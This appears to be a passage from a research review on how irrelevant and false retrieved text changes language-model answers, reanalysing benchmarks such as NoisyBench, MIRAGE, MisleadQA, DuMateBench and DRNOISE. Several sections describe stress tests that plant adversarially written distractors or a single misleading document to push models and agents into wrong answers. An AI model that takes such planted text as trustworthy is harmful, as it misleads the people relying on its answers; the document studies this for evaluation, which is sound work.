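Training made the model slightly more robust as measured by noise drop, but its worst tail grew by 16.2 points. Part of that growth may only reflect the model's higher accuracy, since a model that gives more right answers has more answers that noise can degrade.

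### Flips when the text comes from a search

Zhang and colleagues asked their questions without any retrieved evidence, so the models had to answer from their training. In RAG, the answer is often in the prompt, and a model that can copy the answer instead of recalling it might give more stable answers. But real distractors can suggest a wrong answer, which nonsense can't. Applying the result to RAG is therefore an inference that needs its own tests.

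The closest test so far changed the document collection instead of injecting noise. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) gave a DeepSeek model eight web documents per question, retrieved first from one seventh of an index and then from all of it. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents were the same in both conditions. They asked each of 400 questions from Natural Questions twice under each condition.

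Exact match fell by 1.5 points, the net result of 46 losses and 34 gains in 800 comparisons. In another 155 comparisons, the answer changed but didn't match the reference before or after. These changes don't affect the exact match score, even though a user would see a different answer. Some of those answers may have been right but too wordy to match the reference exactly.

Ning and Li used the repeated runs to remove ordinary variation. A judging model marked answers as different in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons between the two collections, but also in 10.9% of comparisons within the same collection. They attribute the difference, 10.25 points, to the larger collection. For 40 of the 400 questions, both runs agreed on one answer before the expansion and on another after it. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model answered *Devastator*, the reference answer, in both runs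 before the expansion and *Executor*, a different ship, in both runs after it.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, switching from a small document collection to a larger one raised exact match by 1.25 points, with 35 gains and 30 losses. This is good evidence that new search results can change many answers while accuracy stays nearly level. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because the larger collection could also supply better documents. For example, when asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, the model abstained twice with the small collection and correctly named Polly Walker twice with the large one.

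Changes meant to improve answers can also make some worse. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model could read up to two more paragraphs for any of 6,000 questions. The extra reading turned 211 inexact answers into exact ones and 83 exact answers into inexact ones. Irankhah and Arif found losses in retrieval too. On HotpotQA, replacing a word-matching search with BGE, which searches by meaning, put at least one relevant passage in the top ten for 747 more questions but lost it for 143.

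The losses were heavier under a stricter standard, which requires the search to find every relevant passage. The old search met this standard for 2,432 questions, and BGE missed at least one relevant passage for 334 of them (13.7%). But when Irankhah and Arif passed the results to a small model, only some of the retrieval losses led to wrong answers.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a paper on agent memory, tested the effect of giving a model a memory from an unrelated task. Of the cases the model got right without the memory, it got 14.5% wrong with it. One existing RAG measure, Cao and colleagues' no-degradation rate, does measure results question by question.

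### When flips that cancel matter

For some uses, the average is the right thing to measure. If a company uses a model to tag a million old documents and every mistake is equally bad, 12 new errors and 11 corrected ones are nearly as good as no change.

Flips matter when people or programs depend on particular answers. Ning and Li list regression tests, automated workflows and stored answers that a system reuses as examples. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a voice assistant that suddenly misunderstands a request its owner makes often, an error that fixing some other request doesn't make up for.

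Individual answers also matter when some errors do more harm than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file, or an agent that fails on known tasks from one that fails at random. A team can have a person review the tasks a model is known to fail, but not if irrelevant text keeps changing which tasks those are.

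Even so, Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores would miss flips between right and wrong answers that cancel out. Each score is the average accuracy under altered conditions divided by the average accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The altered conditions are tool failures, reformatted data and reworded instructions, but the same formula would give Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a perfect score on GPQA, despite the 21.5 points lost in its worst tail.

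Irrelevant text may change how often an agent completes a multi-step task, even if gains on some steps offset losses on others and leave the average accuracy unchanged. If an agent gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time, and all ten must succeed, it completes the task 35% of the time. If irrelevant text then lowers accuracy to 40% on one step and raises it to 100% on five others, the average is still 90%, but the agent completes the task only 26% of the time.

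A question-by-question test takes many runs, so whether to do one depends on how long each run takes. At CraniMem's published speeds on Qwen2.5-7B, generating 20 clean and 20 noisy answers to each of Mody and colleagues' 100 questions would take almost four days, even at one turn per question. The worst tail would contain ten questions.

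## Why do some studies report collapse and others almost no effect?

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that distractors lowered one model's average score by 80.6%. Cao and colleagues gave models of a similar age up to 100 search results per question and concluded that the models were generally robust. Both findings can be true because the teams used different noise, baselines and ways of averaging.

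Three other studies help explain the difference. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents given unclear requests and unreliable tools. *MIRAGE* replaces true passages with false ones, and *DuMateBench* fills an agent's workspace with files it doesn't need.

| Study | Models include | Noise | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Pro, gpt-oss-120b | A random document, a random chat or a hard distractor | The same problem alone | Average score falls by 7.6% to 80.6% |
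| *AgentNoiseBench* | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unclear requests, failed tools, wrong outputs, redundant text | The same task without noise | Average loss of 20.8% |
| *MIRAGE* | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini | False versions of all 20 passages | The true versions | Score falls by 33.5% to 85.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whatever an ordinary search returns | No passages, fewer passages or another order | Above 75% on all three robustness measures |
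| *DuMateBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Old, duplicate, conflicting and corrupted files | The workspace with only its original clutter | Loss of 1.67 to 20.08 points |

### The average behind the 80.6% drop

Lee and colleagues built the NoisyBench benchmark from eleven datasets on retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They test each model on every problem under four conditions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that problem. After filtering out distractors that might help, they had 2,766 problems per condition.

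The 80.6% drop belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, under hard distractors. To get one score per condition, Lee and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the eleven datasets:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₁₁)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can determine a harmonic mean almost by itself. With hard distractors, this model scored 0.8 on the retail part of TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, and between 8.1 and 61.0 on the other ten datasets. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the other ten reciprocals add up to 0.49. The harmonic mean is therefore 11 divided by 1.74, or 6.3, compared with 32.4 without distractors.

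The arithmetic mean of the same scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Without the retail dataset, the harmonic mean falls by only 51%. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from that one dataset, on which the model scored just 10.2 without distractors.

The table compares the two averages for all seven models under hard distractors. The arithmetic means are calculated from the published scores.

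| Model | Harmonic mean, clean | Harmonic mean, noisy | Drop | Arithmetic mean, clean | Arithmetic mean, noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 45.6 | 35% | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 35.0 | 40% | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% |
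| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 32.7 | 44% | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

For the other six models, the arithmetic drop is a tenth to a third smaller than the published one. It is still large, at 21% to 36%, so the choice of average explains the most extreme figure but not why NoisyBench reports so much more damage than Cao and colleagues do.

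The harmonic mean also exaggerates the effect of random text. Lee and colleagues cite a 64.2% drop in the small DeepSeek model's harmonic mean as a sign that even irrelevant documents can disrupt reasoning, but the arithmetic mean fell by 25%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, random documents lowered the harmonic mean by 9% and the arithmetic mean by 8%.

Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, but the paper's table lists their two examples under hard distractors. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard distractors, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chats, 84.0 and 85.0. The claim still has some support, because random text badly hurt some models on alignment tests. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 82.0 to 54.0 on BBQ with random documents.

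Lee and colleagues also tried to make three of the open models more resistant to distractors. Changing the prompt made little consistent difference, and fine-tuning on example answers usually lowered the noisy scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, mostly helped, and it helped more when it also rewarded the model for identifying the useful source text in its reasoning. Combining the two rewards gave the highest published average for all three models under all three kinds of distractor.

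These gains need the same caution as the drops. The small DeepSeek model improved by 306% under hard distractors when scores were averaged with the harmonic mean, but by 58% with the arithmetic mean. Another published gain, 55.4% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be a mistake. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. The training table also has no clean scores, so it shows that answers improved under noise but not that the gap between clean and noisy scores narrowed.

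### False text and broken tools

*AgentNoiseBench* reports an average loss of 20.8% across 24 models, but most of the noise it tests is not irrelevant text. Only two of its ten kinds of noise, five from users and five from tools, are redundant information. The others include contradictory instructions, tools that fail to run, cut-off results and factual errors. Failed tools did the most damage on the tool side, which is unsurprising because an agent gets no evidence from a search that returns an error. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of redundant text as relatively mild.

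The noise was also deliberately hard. A language model wrote it from a prompt tuned to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. The average loss is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an agent would lose in ordinary use. The tuning doesn't seem to have made the noise especially harmful to o3, which lost 19% of its score under tool noise on tau2-bench, while GPT-5.2 lost 25%.

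The noise in *MIRAGE* is all false text. With all 20 passages falsified, Mistral-7B lost 85.2% of its score on biographies, and GPT-4o-mini lost 33.5% on the AlpacaFact set. This score is an F1 based on checking each claim in a long answer against web search results, so it isn't comparable with token F1. When only half of the passages were false, GPT-5-mini's average over four question sets fell from 82.7 to 54.4, a drop of 34%.

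None of these studies compares false and irrelevant text on equal terms. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 959 multiple-choice questions. One type of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a certain date. The evidence gives the right figure. A true distractor gives the figure for another year or another state, and a false passage gives that same figure for the date in the question, so both point to the same wrong option.

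The table shows how often six open models chose that option on questions they had answered correctly with no passage at all.

| Misleading passage | Alone | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another time, place or entity | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

False text did far more damage in both columns, but the first row matters more for noise tests because the true distractor is what researchers usually mean by a hard distractor. It often misled the models when it was the only text they had, but almost never when the prompt also contained the evidence. Two studies could therefore get opposite results with the same distractors if one leaves the evidence in the prompt and the other removes it.

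The evidence protected the models less well against false text, and the order of the passages mattered a lot. Models chose the wrong option 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the evidence came first. The passages are single statements and the models are fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters), so these percentages may not hold for long prompts or stronger models.

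### What the noisy score is compared with

Cao and colleagues used 1,891 questions from five datasets and retrieved passages with two ordinary search programs. They varied the number of passages (5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100) and their order (as ranked, reversed or reranked), and calculated three measures of robustness.

The no-degradation rate is the share of tests in which the model did at least as well with passages as without them. If a model answers a question correctly both from its training alone and with 10 passages, that test counts as a success. A test also counts as a success whenever the model was wrong without passages, whatever it answers with them, because its score can't fall.

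Retrieval size robustness measures how often a model does at least as well with a larger number of passages as with every smaller number. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 5 and 10 passages, wrongly with 25, and correctly with 50, 75 and 100. Of the five sizes above 5, only 25 gives a worse result than a smaller size, so the model scores 0.8 on that question.

Retrieval order robustness depends on how much the score varies when the same passages come in a different order:

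order robustness = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of the scores across orders

A model scores 1 whether it answers correctly in all three orders or incorrectly in all three, but only 0.06 if it answers correctly in two of them.

None of the three measures compares a noisy prompt with a clean one. Suppose a model can't answer a question from its training, answers it correctly from the evidence alone, and gets it wrong when distractors surround the evidence. This counts as a loss in the noise drop but as a success in the no-degradation rate, because the model was also wrong without passages. Size robustness may not reflect the harm either, since even the smallest test has five passages, some of which are probably distractors. Going from 5 passages to 100 also adds both evidence and noise, and the extra evidence can hide the harm.

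The size of this effect is visible in other studies that report scores with true passages, with none and with false ones.

| Test and model | True passages | No passages | False passages | Loss against true passages | Loss against no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRAGE*, GPT-5-mini | 82.7 | 70.3 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.6 |
| *RAGStress*, DeepSeek R1 | 99.9 | 77.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek R1's loss from false passages is nearly twice as large when measured from its score with clean passages as when measured from its score without passages. If it had scored 80 with false passages instead of 50.4, it would have lost 20 points by the first baseline and gained 3 by the second. All five models in *RAGStress* scored at least 98.6% with clean passages, although their scores without passages ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. Models that score lower without passages gain more from clean ones,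 so they have a larger gain to lose when the passages are false.

Clean retrieval can also make answers worse, and the gap between clean and noisy scores does not measure this harm. Fasolino counted eight questions that the model answered correctly without passages but not with clean ones. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them, because the search had missed the answer and the prompt allowed no other source.

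*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) found this on a larger scale, with 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly without passages. With three "clean" Wikipedia passages, which were supposed to be helpful, it got 28 of those 74 wrong (38%). With three false passages, it got 42 wrong (57%), so the drop measured from the clean condition was only 14 answers. An automatic search selected the clean passages and nobody checked them by hand, so some may have been distractors.

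The same result also shows how lenient the no-degradation rate can be. GPT-4o lost 38% of its right answers when given supposedly clean passages. But its no-degradation rate would still be 72%, because it had already answered 26 of the 100 questions wrong and those could not get worse. That is not far below the 75% that Cao and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness.

A model that is always wrong would score perfectly on these measures, so Cao and colleagues also report a version that multiplies robustness by accuracy. They also estimate how much each model would gain from perfect robustness to extra passages. To do this, they increase the number of passages and keep the model's best answer up to that point. GPT-5 would gain 8 points and Qwen3-4B would gain 15. These estimates are probably too high, because keeping the best of many attempts also counts lucky answers, but they suggest that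 "generally robust" models still lose a fair number of correct answers when passages are added.

Accuracy can drop sharply even when the baseline is the model without passages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a new language model, describes a test in which every prompt starts with four worked questions and answers. In the noisy condition, these examples come with documents that support their answers, but the real question comes with documents that don't contain its answer. Accuracy fell by 30% to 40% compared with the same prompt without documents. The examples may have increased the drop, since they show the model that the answer is in the documents. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents, its accuracy fell by only 10%.

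Together with *MisleadQA*, this suggests that much of the disagreement comes from whether the retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer. Cao and colleagues' searches usually found the answer, so their models could ignore the distractors and still have evidence to use.

### The task and the software around the model

Results also vary widely between tasks within one study. Cao and colleagues' figures of more than 75% are averages over all five datasets. On WixQA, which asks for long answers to customer-support questions, size robustness was only about 47%. This is partly because long answers get a graded score instead of right or wrong, and any decrease, however small, counts as a failure. If the scores varied at random, with no ties, a model would pass 29% of the time. The WixQA result is better than that, but it reflects ordinary variation in long answers as well as harm from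 extra passages.

In NoisyBench, the tasks on which hard distractors do most harm depend on the model.

| Dataset | Gemini-2.5-Pro, clean | Gemini-2.5-Pro, noisy | gpt-oss-120b, clean | gpt-oss-120b, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 33.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| SealQA | 65.6 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 37.6 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 87.7 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| TauBench retail | 74.8 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 25.4 |

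Gemini-2.5-Pro and gpt-oss-120b both lost many points on customer-service tasks and few on mathematics. On one of the two retrieval datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51 points and gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5. The pattern reversed on the other, SealQA, so a study that used only SealQA would have found that distractors had almost no effect on Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that NoisyBench's distractors lower SealQA scores by only about 1%. This is roughly right for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but gpt-oss-120b lost 22.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 19.0.

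Their own tests show how much the subject of the questions matters. They asked about facts that change quickly, such as records and recent news, where a web search returns both old and new versions. When a model got a question wrong, they ran it again with only the right documents, then with those documents plus the rest of the search results. If the model succeeded with only the right documents but failed when the rest were added, they attributed the error to distraction. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, distraction by conflicting documents was the main cause of failure, ahead of failed searches.

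Two differences could explain why this looks like the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found, even though both teams used real searches. Wikipedia passages about settled facts seldom contradict each other, while pages about the latest record often do. Hu and colleagues also studied only wrong answers. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of their questions correctly, so distraction can be the leading cause of its errors and still affect a minority of its answers.

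The software around the model matters too. In *DuMateBench*, all five agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 200 office and coding tasks. At the highest noise level, the experimenters altered or duplicated up to ten files per task. The scores combine a checklist with a grade from another language model.

| Agent | Original workspace | High noise | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
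| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.7 | 2% |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.5 | 16% |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.5 | 13% |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.5 | 23% |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.1 | 25% |

Claude Code, Hermes and OpenCode scored nearly the same in the original workspace, but OpenCode's score fell about half as much as the other two. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference comes from how the agents search, open or check files.

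DuMate's small loss is harder to interpret. The tasks came from real sessions on the DuMate platform, so the agent may suit them unusually well. Several of the paper's authors also work at Baidu. DuMate averaged 1,039 seconds per task with this model, compared with 300 for OpenClaw, and may have used the extra time to check which files were current.

The original workspaces already contained old drafts and unrelated files that real users had left there, and all the conditions included network failures. The losses therefore measure the effect of additional clutter, and they might have been larger in a comparison with a tidy workspace.

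### Whether newer models cope better

Many of the largest drops come from old or small models, which leaves open whether newer models have the same problem. *VELD-QA* (October 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models on questions about long documents with charts and tables. It compares each model's score when the model gets only the right pages with its score when it gets the three pages a search ranks highest.

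GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points when the three pages included everything they needed, and 35 to 39 points when the search missed a needed page. For these models, distraction is now a much smaller problem than missing evidence, at least when there are only one or two extra pages.

Older Gemini models did much worse on the same test. With every needed page in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. This is good evidence that models differ in how well they handle irrelevant text. But because the older models are all Google's, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the models' age or their maker.

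A model's size may matter as much as its age. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Daniel Caldas Velasquez and de Souza, 2025) compared 13 models on questions about news articles at several noise levels. Open models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated noise as well as the best closed models. Reasoning also helps, since the GPT and Qwen models became clearly less robust, even on simple questions, when Cao and colleagues turned it off or down to its minimum.

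However, newer models are still not robust to false text. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds a single misleading document to the material a research agent can search. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and MiMo v2.5's from 82.0% to 1.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy with the misleading document, at 26.0%. In a check of 100 tasks, the agent retrieved the true information every time, with or without the misleading document. But it averaged 4.5 searches with the document and 7.1 without it, which suggests that it stopped searching once it had found a plausible answer.

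One misleading document lowered GPT-5.4's score by 66 points. In *VELD-QA*, where the extra pages came from an ordinary search, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost at most 4.2 points as long as they had the evidence. The tasks and models differ, but both results involve recent models, so the type of noise seems to explain why some studies report collapse better than a model's age does.
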